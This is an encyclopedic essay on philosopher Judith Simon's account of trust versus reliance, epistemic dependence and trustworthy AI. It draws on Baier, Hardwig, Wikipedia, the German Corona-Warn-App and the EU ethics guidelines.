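# Judith Simon on trust, trustworthiness and reliance on AI systems

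## Trust, reliance and depending on others for knowledge

The philosopher Judith Simon asks whether people can trust a machine or can only rely on it, as they rely on a clock or a bridge. In a talk abstract in Universität Hamburg's 2022 notice of the conference *Trust, Distrust and Forgiveness*, she answers that people can trust artificial intelligence (AI) if they conceive of it as a network of technologies and human actors, and that they should trust it if and only if it is trustworthy. Her argument depends largely on the meanings of "trust" and "trustworthy", which she takes from an older literature about trust between people.

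Simon studied psychology in Berlin and received a doctorate in philosophy from the University of Vienna in 2010. According to the German Ethics Council's *Prof. Dr. phil. Judith Simon*, she led a research project in Vienna from 2011 to 2016 on epistemic trust, or trust in someone or something as a source of knowledge. She has held the chair for Ethics in Information Technologies at Universität Hamburg since 2017. In 2018 she joined the Council, which advises the German parliament and government on ethical questions, and she was its vice chair from 2024 until June 2026. That month, according to the university's *Prof. Dr. Judith Simon*, she became a member of the European Commission's Scientific Panel for the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI.

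### Trust and reliance

If your alarm clock breaks in the night and you miss an early train, you will be annoyed, but it would be odd to feel that the clock had betrayed you. You would have a complaint, though, against a friend who had promised to wake you and did not bother.

To rely on someone or something is to act on the expectation that they will perform as needed. One can do this and still have doubts. Most philosophers hold that trust is reliance plus some further factor, but they disagree about what that factor is. Carolyn McLeod's *Trust*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the example of an alarm clock to show what the factor must explain. Someone whose alarm clock fails may be disappointed but is not betrayed, whereas failed trust can amount to betrayal.

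The distinction between trust and reliance owes most to the moral philosopher Annette Baier. According to her *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the difference depends on what one is counting on. People can also be merely relied on. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were counting on his routine and not on any concern he had for them. In Baier's other example, someone has poisoned food on a shop's shelves. Customers may keep buying there because they count on the shopkeeper's interest in his profits, or on the poisoner's fear of the new security guards. They trust the shopkeeper only to the extent that they count on him to want them unharmed.

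Baier drew on such cases to define trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or to a lack of good will. The person who trusts gives someone else an opportunity to do harm and is confident that they will not take it. The word "accepted" is slightly misleading because it suggests a decision. Baier corrected this in *Response to Olli Lagerspetz* (1997), where she denied that trust has to begin with a voluntary act or that the truster must think of possible betrayals. For example, a passenger who falls asleep on a train trusts the strangers in the carriage without having decided to.

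Trust also differs from security because it involves vulnerability. If the outcome were guaranteed, there would be no need to trust anyone, and a person who monitors someone else closely enough has stopped trusting them.

McLeod's entry collects many criticisms of Baier's appeal to good will. Good will may not be necessary for trust, because we seem to trust strangers without supposing that they have any particular good will toward us. Relying on good will may not be sufficient either, because a confidence trickster relies on the victim's good will without trusting the victim. Some philosophers have therefore replaced good will with a moral commitment by the person trusted, or with the expectation that this person owes us good will. Others hold what McLeod, following Karen Jones, calls risk-assessment views, on which to trust people is to judge that the risk of relying on them is low, whatever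 their motives.

The answer to Simon's question depends heavily on this dispute. If trust is only a favourable estimate of risk, one can obviously trust a machine, and the question is hardly worth asking. It becomes difficult only on accounts that distinguish trust from reliance. The usual objection to risk-assessment views, which seems fair, is that they cannot distinguish trusting a friend from relying on an alarm clock. This objection does not settle which of the richer accounts is right, but Simon's argument requires only the weaker claim that trust in the full sense has some moral component.

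In *Trust in engineering*, the philosopher Philip Nickel holds that people who use a bridge rely on the structure directly and trust the engineers responsible for it indirectly. He suggests that saying I trust a bridge to hold my car arguably adds nothing to saying I rely on it to do so. But he also recalls the bridge near Quebec City that collapsed during construction in 1907, killing dozens of workers. The blame went largely to the consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, and public confidence in the whole engineering profession suffered.

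Trust is also limited in scope. Baier proposed treating it as a three-place relation, in which A trusts B with some valued thing C. Simon (2024) uses the variant "A trusts B with respect to X" in her slides for a lecture in Göttingen, *Vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz* ("trustworthy artificial intelligence"). For example, she trusts her doctor to make a medical diagnosis, but not to repair her car.

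The third place matters because whoever is trusted with X usually has discretion over how to look after it, and can go wrong by doing too much as well as too little. Baier's example is a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it. He has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if he meant well. A survey question such as "do you trust AI?" is also incomplete until someone adds what AI is being trusted with.

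Simon allows B to be many kinds of entity. Her slides list persons, from a partner to a stranger; institutions, such as the federal government; and abstract entities, such as science or the media. Technologies and AI come last, each with a question mark.

### Trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude of the person who trusts. Trustworthiness is a property of the person they trust, and roughly means being competent and willing to do the thing in question, perhaps for the right sort of reason. Someone can have good grounds to trust a person who is not trustworthy. For example, a patient who checks a surgeon's diploma and references trusts reasonably, but that trust is misplaced if the diploma is a skilful forgery. People can also fail to trust someone who is trustworthy. Rolin, in *Trust in Science*, a chapter in the Routledge Handbook of Trust and Philosophy that Simon edited in 2020, describes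 testimonial injustice, where a listener's racist or sexist prejudice lowers the credibility they give to a speaker who deserves to be believed.

Mistakes about trustworthiness matter morally in a way that mistakes about reliability usually don't. Another chapter of *The Routledge Handbook of Trust and Philosophy* (2020) discusses the philosopher Katherine Hawley's observation that I should feel remorse and apologize if I discover that I have wrongly distrusted you, but not if I merely failed to notice that you are reliably sociable.

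Simon gives trustworthiness priority over trust in questions of what people ought to do. In the abstract of her Dublin lecture *Trust, Trustworthiness and Knowledge in a Digital Age*, she argues that trust is valuable only if it is placed in those who will prove trustworthy. She adds that our judgments about who is trustworthy easily go wrong and are often biased. On this view, a campaign to raise public trust in a technology does good only if the technology deserves that trust, and otherwise does harm.

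### Epistemic dependence

The Dublin abstract is about trusting others to tell us how the world is. Philosophers call such telling testimony. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* explains that testimony happens whenever one person tells something to someone else, not only in court.

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig 1985) is about how much of our knowledge depends on other people. John Hardwig believes that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding, and that his irregular heartbeat is of a certain medical type, but he has no evidence for any of these beliefs. He can imagine how he would get the evidence for any one of them, but not for all of them, because there is too much of it and much of it takes years of training to obtain. Epistemic dependence is having to rely on others for much of what one knows.

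Hardwig thinks such beliefs can be rational, and his defence rests on what he later called the principle of testimony. If A has good reason to think that B's belief in a claim is well founded, then A also has good reason to accept the claim. Hardwig holds that A's belief can be rational even if A has not done the research and could not do it, cannot judge the quality of B's evidence, and might not understand that evidence if B explained it. Otherwise, he argues, most beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, with the absurd result that people would become less rational as their culture's knowledge grew.

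Hardwig admits that this is odd. A's reasons show that B knows what he is talking about, but they add nothing to the case for the claim itself. A chain of people who believe one another must therefore end with somebody who has the evidence.

One might expect scientists to be the exception, since they are the people who do check. Hardwig's main example is an article in particle physics with 99 authors, which reported measurements of short-lived "charmed" particles. William Bugg, one of the authors, explained to him how the work went:

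- Making the equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years.
- Some 50 physicists spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting the data.
- Five groups in different regions then went through more than two million pictures and measured 300,000 interesting events, from which they isolated 47 of the kind they wanted.
- One of those groups, with 40 physicists and technicians, put about 60 person-years into roughly a third of the data.

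Many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in their own article. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the result might call for it. A very gifted and long-lived individual would not have done better alone. Bugg expected another group to have a considerably better technique within three years, so a lone researcher's result would have been obsolete long before it was finished.

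A scientist who trusts no one therefore has only the evidence that one person can gather and check in a lifetime, which in a field like this one is very little. Hardwig stated the conclusion in a second paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), which Simon quotes at length in her Göttingen slides: "those who do not trust cannot have the best evidence for their beliefs". In that sense, trust is often more basic than data or arguments, because researchers get these only through trust.

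In the 1985 paper, Hardwig also asks who the knower is in such a case. In his scheme, with names in place of his letters, Ann knows one fact and Ben another. Carla takes Ann's fact on Ann's word and works out what follows from it. David takes Carla's result and Ben's fact on their word, draws the final conclusion and tells Eva. Nobody holds all the evidence. Either David and Eva know the conclusion "vicariously", without possessing the evidence for it, or no individual knows it and only the five together do. Hardwig leaves the choice to the reader, but both options give up the idea of a knower who does not depend on others.

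He probably overstates how complete the deference is. Rolin reports a study of research groups by Susann Wagenknecht, who found that scientists seldom believe a colleague on personal trust alone. They ask questions, compare the answers with what they already know and come to understand part of the evidence. This makes scientists less dependent on their colleagues, but still dependent, and a layperson can do much less of this checking.

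### What a trusted colleague needs

If A must lean on B, the next thing to ask is what B has to be like. Simon takes three requirements from Hardwig's 1991 paper. Scientists must be able to trust one another's competence, their honesty and their epistemic self-assessment, that is, a sound sense of where their own knowledge ends. (Rolin finds a fourth in the same paper, conscientiousness.)

Each of the three guards against a different failure. An incompetent colleague has bad reasons for the claim, while a dishonest one may have good reasons but report something else. The third failure is easier to overlook. A competent and sincere colleague will still mislead people if she speaks as confidently just outside her field as within it.

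The list mixes epistemic and moral requirements. Competence is epistemic because it concerns whether B is in a position to know, while honesty is moral. Self-assessment seems epistemic, but admitting the limits of one's knowledge can also take some integrity when a reputation is at stake. For Hardwig, even competence depends on moral character, because becoming knowledgeable and staying current take self-discipline and persistence.

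The moral part matters more the less A can check, as Hardwig had already noticed in 1985. Arguing in bad faith matters little among peers, because they can test the argument, but a layperson who cannot test it has good reason to ask whether the expert is lying, has a stake in the outcome or is covering for colleagues.

Rolin sets out several objections to the idea that good institutions could make the moral requirement unnecessary. On this proposal, if fraud reliably ended careers, A would need to know only that B is self-interested and that the penalties are stiff. Baier would call this reliance rather than trust, as when customers count on the shopkeeper's love of profit. Karen Frost-Arnold objects that the proposal assumes someone will always detect cheating and be able to punish it, whereas peer review does not audit every stage of research, and journals and universities can impose discipline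 only locally. Torsten Wilholt argues that scientists make moral judgments on behalf of everyone who later relies on their results, even when no one is cheating, because accepting a hypothesis means deciding how much risk of error is tolerable, and that depends on who would suffer if it turned out false. Hardwig's own reply was that there are no "people-proof" institutions. Rolin concludes that evidence about character and evidence about institutions can each support rational trust and that they work best together, which is more plausible than either extreme.

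Simon concludes from Hardwig's work that trust and trustworthiness have both epistemic and moral components, and she applies this to AI. A machine can meet something like the competence requirement, since a thermometer gives accurate readings and a program may classify scans well. But people don't call a thermometer honest, and it has no good will. Simon therefore holds that trust in the strong sense can apply to AI only if one counts the people who build, run and are responsible for the technology as part of the system.

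## 2010 to 2020: from trust on the Web to the Handbook of Trust and Philosophy

Simon first wrote about trust in machines in connection with the Web. In her Vienna dissertation, *Knowing Together* (Simon, 2010), she examined websites where many people produce or sort knowledge together, such as Wikipedia, social bookmarking services and the recommender systems that suggest books or films. She found that philosophers who wrote about shared knowledge mostly left technology out, and that those who included it tended to treat computers as a means of passing on knowledge that people already had. Wikipedia does not fit that description, because its articles are produced through software that lets strangers rewrite each other's sentences, records every change and makes changes easy to undo.

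She therefore treated such a site as a socio-technical system, a single whole made up of technologies and the people and organisations that design, run, use and oversee them. She took the idea from science and technology studies, which examines how technologies and societies shape each other.

### Why trust and knowledge need each other

In the dissertation and a journal article of the same year, Simon argues that trust and knowledge depend on each other. Knowledge needs trust because, as Hardwig argued, nobody can check everything. Simon extends his point from trust in colleagues to trust in instruments, methods, written sources and, in the end, one's own senses.

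Trust needs knowledge because someone who knows nothing about a source can only trust it blindly. People usually know something. A patient reading about a drug online may know that the manufacturer runs the website, or that the advice contradicts what her doctor told her. She took the doctor's advice on trust too, so her trust depends on knowledge that itself depends on trust. This circle is harmless as long as she can revise any of these beliefs in light of the others.

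Simon holds that people should trust by default and stay alert for signs that a source is incompetent or dishonest. The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and his colleagues call this attitude epistemic vigilance. Vigilant people have to avoid both trusting bad sources, which spreads error, and distrusting good ones, which stops knowledge from spreading.

Outsiders can seldom judge competence or honesty directly, so they go by signs. The historian Steven Shapin found that in the early days of English experimental science, people believed gentlemen because a man who did not have to work for a living seemed to have no motive to lie. The philosopher Philip Kitcher describes how scientists judge one another's competence by past results or by the standing of an institution. Such signs save time, but they also introduce prejudice, as when people who believed gentlemen discounted the word of everyone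 who worked for a living.

Simon denies that checking experts is an alternative to trust, although some philosophers thought it could make trust in experts unnecessary. In 2001, Alvin Goldman described how novices might check an expert by looking at the expert's track record, or by asking other experts about the claim or the person making it. Simon agrees that these checks are often useful, but the novice still has to trust the other experts and whoever supplied the track record. Checking makes trust more rational by basing it on some knowledge.

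This reply succeeds against the idea that checks could entirely replace trust in other people. It is weaker where novices can check a result themselves. Anyone can see whether an eclipse comes on the predicted day, and then they need to trust only their own eyes. Simon would still call that trust. She widened McLeod's definition of trust, an attitude towards people we hope will be trustworthy, to cover content, mechanisms and non-human agents. When applied to a mechanism, this wider notion lacks the moral expectation that separates trust from reliance. Much of what Simon called trust in 2010 was therefore reliance under Baier's distinction.

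### Wikipedia and the case for transparency

Wikipedia had 65 million users a month when Simon wrote, although it lacks most of the usual signs of trustworthiness. Contributors need no qualifications and can remain anonymous, so a reader can judge neither their competence nor their honesty. Simon concludes that people who trust Wikipedia trust its procedure rather than its contributors, which she calls procedural trust. Many people with different views can correct an article immediately, and the site shows who changed what, so someone is likely to notice an error, though nobody guarantees it. By that autumn, Conway (2010) had included the argument in the slides for a University of Michigan course on ethics and information technology.

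Simon discusses tools that help readers judge a particular article, because a good procedure makes articles good on average but somebody may still have inserted a lie into that article a minute ago.

One was WikiScanner, which Virgil Griffith, a graduate student at Caltech, developed after it emerged that US congressional offices had been editing their own members' entries. The program, which drew wide press coverage in 2007, traced the internet addresses behind anonymous edits and showed that many organisations had changed articles to serve their own interests. Simon compares this to Shapin's test for gentlemen. A reader still cannot tell whether an anonymous editor is honest, but can find out whether the edit came from someone with a stake in the subject and, if so, trust the passage less.

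Another tool, WikiDashboard, charts who has edited an article and when. A chart that reveals a long quarrel lowers a reader's trust in that article, but Simon thinks the tool makes Wikipedia as a whole more trustworthy. She likens it to publishing a measurement with its margin of error. She acknowledges that the chart shows that two editors are fighting, but not which one is adding the error and which is removing it.

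Many readers would also find the charts too complicated. Simon imagines a traffic light at the top of each article, which a program would turn red, yellow or green according to the editing history. But readers who go by the light must trust the program, and its workings are even less visible to them than Wikipedia's.

### Trust in algorithms

Simon was already writing about trust in algorithms in 2010. The American writer Clay Shirky had proposed the term "algorithmic authority" a year earlier. He meant the authority that people give to a process that combines material from unvetted sources without an editor checking the results, such as Google's search ranking. People start to trust such a process when it gives good results, and it becomes an authority once they see that others trust it too.

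Simon worries that the formulas are usually secret or incomprehensible, so users cannot assess their biases. She illustrates this with a comparison by the computer scientists Paolo Massa and Paolo Avesani of two ways to calculate how far a website's users should trust one another. A global metric gives each user a single score for the whole community, while a local metric gives a score that depends on who is asking. If half the users trust Ann's film reviews and half distrust them, a global metric averages these opinions to about zero, and her reviews no longer count for anyone. With a local metric, they would still be recommended to people who share her taste. A programmer who chooses the global metric has decided that controversial people do not matter, and users will probably never know about the choice.

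Simon therefore holds that vigilance requires transparency. People must be able to find out who supplied a claim, what supports it and how the system processed it, and designers have a duty to make this possible. Transparency is most needed when the source is an unknown person or an algorithm.

Researchers disagree about how vigilant people are online. Origgi (2012), one of Simon's supervisors in Paris, observed that modern democracies tame distrust with contracts, laws and transparent procedures, whereas trust on the social Web is naive and blind. Genot and Olsson (2017), in *Do we Trust Blindly on the Web?*, compared Origgi's claims with research on how people behave online. They found good evidence, including an eye-tracking study, that search engine users attend mainly to the top results. The evidence about social networks was much weaker, and they concluded that people online mostly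 decide whom to trust in light of their own goals and expectations.

Simon's statement that "we do not trust blindly" therefore holds for some online behaviour but fits search engines badly. She concedes that users often trust algorithms blindly because they cannot see inside them. Her main claim, that people should be vigilant, does not depend on how many of them are.

Levy's *In Trust We Trust* (2022) also gives a reason for caution about that claim. He considers two betrayals of trust in academic life, hoax articles submitted to journals and a false identity on social media. He argues that people who deliberately trust less in such settings risk destroying trust altogether, and that they should instead trust their networks to filter out deception. Simon also starts from trust by default, so she and Levy disagree mostly about who should do the filtering. Levy leaves it largely to the network,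 while Simon in 2010 wanted to equip individual readers to do it. Her later work also took some of the burden off individuals.

### Epistemic responsibility

The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) gave Simon's Vienna project on epistemic trust about €200,000. According to the project's final report, the notion of epistemic responsibility proved particularly useful. It means the duties of a knower, such as giving evidence for claims and revising beliefs when the evidence changes.

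In 2015, Simon set out her account of responsibility in knowing from two perspectives. Individuals have to ask what it means to know responsibly, and those who govern or design systems have to ask what it takes to make this possible. Someone whose search engine personalises its results, for example, may be unable to tell what it has left out, and Simon asks how anyone can know responsibly if they cannot assess their sources. She thinks people need to be able to access, understand and even trick the systems that profile them.

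In the same year, Simon and Shklovski argued in *Lessening the Burden of Individualized Responsibility in the Socio-technical World* that information alone will not achieve this. Smartphone users often do not read the licence agreements they accept, or cannot follow the technical language. Many eventually give up when faced with an endless series of such decisions. A company that discloses everything may then be shifting responsibility onto its customers, which the paper compares with informed consent in medicine. Simon and Shklovski like the idea of services that grade apps for privacy, but they also want data protection law and technical limits on what an app can collect, because users would still have to look up the grades. This is a substantial correction to the 2010 argument, which relied mainly on transparency.

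### Accountability and responsibility

Responsibility for what a computer system does is often hard to assign because so many people are involved. Simon approaches the problem with a distinction that Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders drew in 2004. They count something as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, acts autonomously and adapts, even if it has no intentions or free will. They hold that any such agent can be accountable for what it does, but only a being with intentions can be responsible.

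Simon gives the example of a car crash. If an ordinary car crashes, the driver is to blame for negligence or ill will, or perhaps the manufacturer is, if a technical flaw caused the accident. If a driverless car crashes while driving autonomously and adaptively, the car itself may be accountable, but it cannot be responsible. "Accountable" here means little more than being the agent whose action caused the crash. The word is slightly misleading, because it normally suggests having to explain oneself, which a car cannot do.

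Simon denies responsibility only to the artefact in isolation, a qualification that matters a great deal for her later view of AI. A socio-technical compound, such as the car together with the people and companies behind it, can still bear responsibility, presumably because it includes beings with intentions.

Simon takes seriously the worry that responsibility spread over a whole compound may end up with nobody. She draws on the physicist and feminist theorist Karen Barad, who locates agency in arrangements of people and things but denies that this ever excuses people from responsibility for their own part. Simon also distinguishes being responsible from taking responsibility. A minister who resigns over misconduct she knew nothing about takes responsibility for it, and this is an intentional act. Simon writes that only humans can do this, adding "so far?" in brackets. The distinction explains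 why people in a compound must take responsibility, but not how to divide the blame among them when they do not. Simon says that the practical implications still need working out.

The members of a compound also differ greatly in power. Simon's example is the search engine, which consists of code that people and machines write, run and use within companies and markets. In principle there are many ways into the Web, but a few search engines have become what the sociologist Michel Callon called obligatory passage points. Their power comes from their users' habits, though a single user who switches to another search engine changes almost nothing.

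A year later, in *Datatrust*, Rieder and Simon examined why governments had become so enthusiastic about Big Data. They describe a long shift from trusting gentlemen to trusting institutions, and then to trusting numbers produced by strict procedures. Numbers appeal most where people do not trust the officials who use them, because an official who follows a formula does not have to defend a personal judgment. If this is right, a government's faith in data can be a symptom of distrust. In a follow-up article, they called for epistemic vigilance towards data as well.

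### The Routledge Handbook

Simon edited *The Routledge Handbook of Trust and Philosophy* but wrote none of its 31 chapters. The first part has 17 chapters on what trust is, including views from sociology, psychology and game theory. The second has seven chapters on whom to trust, and the third has seven on knowledge, science and technology.

More than half of the Handbook is about what trust is. The chapters on food biotechnology and nanotechnology are in the part on technology, but those on artificial agents and robots are in "Whom to Trust?", next to chapters on governments, the law and oneself. By putting them there, Simon treats whether people can trust robots as a serious question, without committing herself to the view that they can.

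The publisher's page for the *Handbook* carries endorsements from well-known philosophers. Katherine Hawley calls it "a major landmark", and Martin Kusch, who had commented on parts of Simon's dissertation, expects specialists to need it for a decade. The book also seems to have had some use outside philosophy. *Trust Issues* (2025), an anthology from the American research institute Data & Society, cites Naomi Scheman's *Handbook* chapter on trustworthiness alongside Baier.

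Charles Ess rejects trust in machines in *Trust and Information and Communication Technologies* (2020). He starts from the common view that trust is reliance plus something else, citing Sanford Goldberg's chapter. He takes one candidate for this extra element from the philosopher John Weckert, who holds that trust involves choice on both sides. If you trust me, I can choose to honour or betray that trust, but a ladder can't choose whether it holds your weight.

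Weckert thinks that some devices are, or will be, autonomous enough for people to trust them. Ess doubts this because honouring trust takes practical judgment about which norms apply in a particular case, and he does not believe that computers can reproduce it. He also thinks that trust has an emotional side, which machines can only imitate. John Sullins, who wrote the *Handbook*'s chapter on robots, argued in 2012 that giving robots artificial emotions is a deeply unethical trick on people, who respond with real ones. Ess adds that designing a machine to win trust in this way would itself violate trust.

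Ess's argument about judgment is partly a prediction about technology, so it is a weak basis for a claim about what trust is. If machines acquired practical judgment, Ess would have to drop this objection and rely on the one about emotion.

Frances Grodzinsky, Keith Miller and Marty Wolf wrote the chapter on artificial agents, and Ess refers readers to it about trusting the people who develop these agents. This shifts trust from the machine to its makers, much as Nickel shifts it from bridges to engineers.

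Faulkner (2020), in *Testimony and trust*, argues that trust matters only on the assurance theory of testimony, according to which people who tell you something are giving you their word. If what they say is merely evidence, you need only estimate how reliable it is, as you would with a fuel gauge. Much learning from others would then not involve trust, although Simon, like Hardwig, starts from the assumption that it does. On the assurance theory, you can rely on a machine that cannot give its word, but you cannot trust it.

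Miller and Freiman side with Hardwig in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*. Philosophers such as Goldman reply to Hardwig that people usually have enough evidence of an expert's honesty and competence to know what the expert tells them. Boaz Miller answers with the case of a scientist who hears discovery claims from two colleagues, one with sound evidence and one with defective evidence. She has exactly the same grounds for trusting both, but she gains knowledge only from the colleague with sound evidence. So part of what justifies her belief must be in that colleague's possession and not in her own mind. If this is correct, a novice could carry out all of Goldman's checks and still be unable to tell the two cases apart.

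The same chapter discusses whether one can trust a group over and above its members. Alexander Bird thinks the whole scientific community is such a group because its members depend so heavily on each other's work, while Brad Wray thinks only smaller research teams are. Ronald Giere denies that dividing up the work creates such a group. Karin Knorr-Cetina, who studied high-energy physicists at the CERN laboratory, found that they trust "the experiment", meaning the people, the equipment and the process together.

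Knorr-Cetina's finding is the best evidence in Miller and Freiman for Simon's idea that people can trust a socio-technical whole. But the physicists at CERN work on the experiment and know a good deal about how their colleagues and instruments behave, while someone who uses a search engine knows almost nothing about how the company or its code behaves.

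## 2021 to 2024: whether AI can be trusted, and whether it should be

In 2010 Simon applied the word "trust" to mechanisms and algorithms as well as to people, but she later gave this up. Simon and Rieder (2021), in *Trusting the Corona-Warn-App*, argue that technologies by themselves are not proper objects of trust, and that people can place trust only in combinations of humans and artefacts.

Simon extended this into a general argument about AI in two talks, both called "Dis/Trusting AI?", and in her Göttingen lecture of September 2024. The first talk was at the World Ethical Data Forum in October 2022, according to the University of Hamburg's *Talk at WEDF 2022* (2022), and the second was at the University of Twente in January 2023. In the Twente abstract on the University of Hamburg's website, she worries that data-based systems turn biased evidence into "seemingly neutral numbers", and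 asks under what conditions anyone can or should trust them.

### The argument

Simon states her answer briefly. Set out in full, with some reasons supplied from Baier and from Simon's 2015 work on socio-technical compounds, it runs as follows:

1. Trust in the strong sense has a moral component.
2. A machine alone cannot supply this component, because it has no good will and no obligations.
3. AI understood as a socio-technical system can supply it, because the system includes the people who build, run and oversee the machine.
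4. People can therefore trust AI if they understand it as such a system.
5. Trust is justified only if its object is trustworthy.
6. People should therefore trust AI, understood in this way, if and only if it is trustworthy.

In the Göttingen slides, Simon says "only if" where the Twente abstract has "if and only if". The weaker version is easier to defend, because someone who doesn't want to diet has no reason to use even a trustworthy dieting app. Nickel (2011), in *Trust in Technological Systems*, likewise notes that people may know a system is safe and still not trust it, because it does little for them or something else works better.

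Trustworthiness has epistemic and moral requirements, and a system can meet one kind without the other. Durán and Pozzi's survey of the debate, *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (2025), discusses a neural network that classified people as criminals or non-criminals from photographs of their faces, with a reported accuracy of about 95%. Even if that figure were right, a judge who imprisoned people because of the shape of their noses would violate their rights.

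### Four cases

Because trust and trustworthiness can come apart, there are four cases.

| | The system is trustworthy | The system is not trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| **People trust it** | Well-placed trust | Misplaced trust |
| **People distrust it** | Misplaced distrust | Well-placed distrust |

Misplaced trust and misplaced distrust can both harm people. Durán and Pozzi illustrate misplaced trust with the case of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without any medical qualification. Misplaced distrust can lead a patient to refuse an accurate scan and learn of a tumour too late.

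The same system can fall into more than one of these categories. Some programs that detect skin cancer match or outperform doctors in tests, but *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) points out that some do significantly worse on dark skin. One patient may therefore be right to trust a program that another patient should not. Policy documents have also begun to separate trust from trustworthiness, among them Responsible AI UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

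Durán and Pozzi remark that distrust involves a moral criticism that a mere lack of trust does not, so people can lack trust in something without distrusting it. On Simon's view, neither trust nor distrust fits a program considered apart from its makers and operators. Someone who doubts the program declines to rely on it, and can distrust only the system that includes those people.

### The threefold transparency problem

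To tell which case they are in, people need to know whether a system is trustworthy. Simon's slides give three obstacles:

- **Trade secrets.** Companies keep their software secret for business reasons, so outsiders have no access to it.
- **Opaque models.** Deep learning produces models whose workings people cannot follow even with full access.
- **Lack of competence.** Few people are able to check software, even when it is open to inspection.

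A law requiring companies to publish their code would remove only the secrecy. Researchers have built tools to deal with opacity, and Durán and Pozzi describe one applied to a program that classified people by income. The program had classified a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as having a low income although he had $14,000 in capital gains, which is rare among people with low incomes. The tool measured how much each piece of information had influenced the result, and showed that his marital status, relationship and education had mattered most, though one might have suspected that his origin had counted against him.

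Nobody needed to understand the whole model to learn this. But the explanation came from a second program, which may be wrong or could be adjusted by a bank in its own favour. Someone then has to check the second program, perhaps with a third. Durán and Pozzi call this the transparency regress.

They also discuss an alternative, computational reliabilism, in which people accept that a model is opaque and look for other evidence that it is reliable, much as regulators approve a drug after trials. The evidence includes validation tests, the scientific practice behind the model and scrutiny by other researchers. A model that passes these checks can still fail badly in rare cases, and nobody knows how much evidence is enough.

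Reliabilism avoids the problem of opacity but makes the lack of competent people more serious, because someone has to run and interpret the tests. Everyone else must take the testers' word, as Hardwig's layperson does with experts. Simon's third obstacle therefore seems the hardest to overcome.

### The Corona-Warn-App

The German Corona-Warn-App told people when they had been near someone who later tested positive for COVID-19. Germany launched it on 16 June 2020, and it used Bluetooth to measure the distance between phones, according to Zimmermann et al (2021).

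Users of the app depended on several parties for different things. The Robert Koch Institute, the public health agency that issued it, had to handle test results properly. SAP and Deutsche Telekom had to write secure code. Apple and Google, whose operating systems ran the phones, had to process the Bluetooth signals without exploiting them. Other users had to report their infections.

Häring, Gerlitz and colleagues (2021) recount in *Never ever or no matter what* that the public argument about contact-tracing apps was mainly over whether the design should be centralised or decentralised. In both designs, phones near each other exchange random codes. In a centralised design, a server collects the codes and works out who has been near whom. Users have to trust whoever runs the server not to reconstruct their social contacts or pass them to the police. In a decentralised design, each phone downloads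 the codes of people who have tested positive and looks for matches itself.

The German government first favoured a central server but switched to the decentralised design in April 2020, after many computer scientists had protested and Apple and Google had announced an interface built for it. Users now had to trust the state with much less but depended more on Apple and Google, whose software generated and exchanged the codes. PERITIA's *Governing “Big Tech” in a European, Trustworthy Way*, which introduces the journal issue containing Simon and Rieder's study, describes the design process as a negotiation between governments, institutions, the owners of the technology and its users.

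Simon and Rieder conclude that everyone involved has epistemic and moral duties, and they extend these duties to public debate about a technology. This is plausible, since people may trust an app too much if a politician oversells it, or too little if a commentator exaggerates its dangers.

They also hold that trust and trustworthiness come in degrees. A person could trust the app to protect their privacy, for example, but doubt that it prevented infections. Shortly before the launch, the ethicist Robert Ranisch argued that there was no sound scientific basis for justified trust, according to the University of Tübingen's *Trust in the Corona warning App* (2020). By 1 September people had downloaded the app 17.8 million times, but nobody could say exactly how many users had reported a positive test through it, according to Science Media Center's *Was haben Corona-Apps bisher gebracht* ("What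 have corona apps achieved so far").

A year after the launch, the political scientist Simon Munzert and a survey company questioned 2,099 smartphone users, half of whom did not believe the app was useful. In the Hertie School's *Simon Munzert says more education needed for uptake of Germany's virus-tracking app*, he attributes this to a misperception of how the app works. If he is right, their distrust was misplaced by then, but doubts would have been reasonable in the summer of 2020. The decentralised design had dealt with a worry about privacy, but it was no evidence that the app worked.

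### The European guidelines

The European Commission's expert group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019. As Zanotti and colleagues explain, the guidelines start from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The group turned these into seven requirements, which cover human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, non-discrimination, the wellbeing of society and the environment, and accountability. Accuracy is only part of technical robustness, so a very accurate system could still fail to meet most of the requirements.

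The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy. His objection applies to the technology alone, but the guidelines also require the people and organisations around it to be trustworthy, which is close to Simon's view.

Rieder, Simon and Wong (2021), in *Mapping the Stony Road toward Trustworthy AI*, trace the notion of trustworthy AI to mounting public criticism of AI in sensitive areas of life. They report that some people saw the guidelines as an important step, while others thought they distracted from real regulation. That worry has turned out to be exaggerated, since the guidelines helped inspire the AI Act. Rieder and colleagues discuss epistemic obstacles and moral requirements, then argue for a "trustworthy AI culture" that protects foundational values. The word "culture" suits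 Simon's account because it makes trustworthiness a matter of how people work rather than a feature engineers can add to a product.

Fairness shows why a list of principles is not enough. Simon's slides name several mathematical measures of fairness, such as equal accuracy across groups and equality of opportunity. These measures can conflict, so developers must decide whom to protect first. Simon holds that they need both ethical and mathematical expertise to choose and justify a measure.

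### Rival accounts

According to Durán and Pozzi, philosophers are still deeply divided over whether anyone can trust AI. Those who think this is possible agree on little except that the AI must first be reliable.

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. Passengers can have confidence in a self-driving car, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. But Ryan thinks trust also involves the possibility of betrayal and a belief that the trusted party acts from good will or commitment, and a car has no motives. He dismisses accounts that treat trust as mere prediction, using Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears sanctions. The example is much like Baier's shopkeeper.

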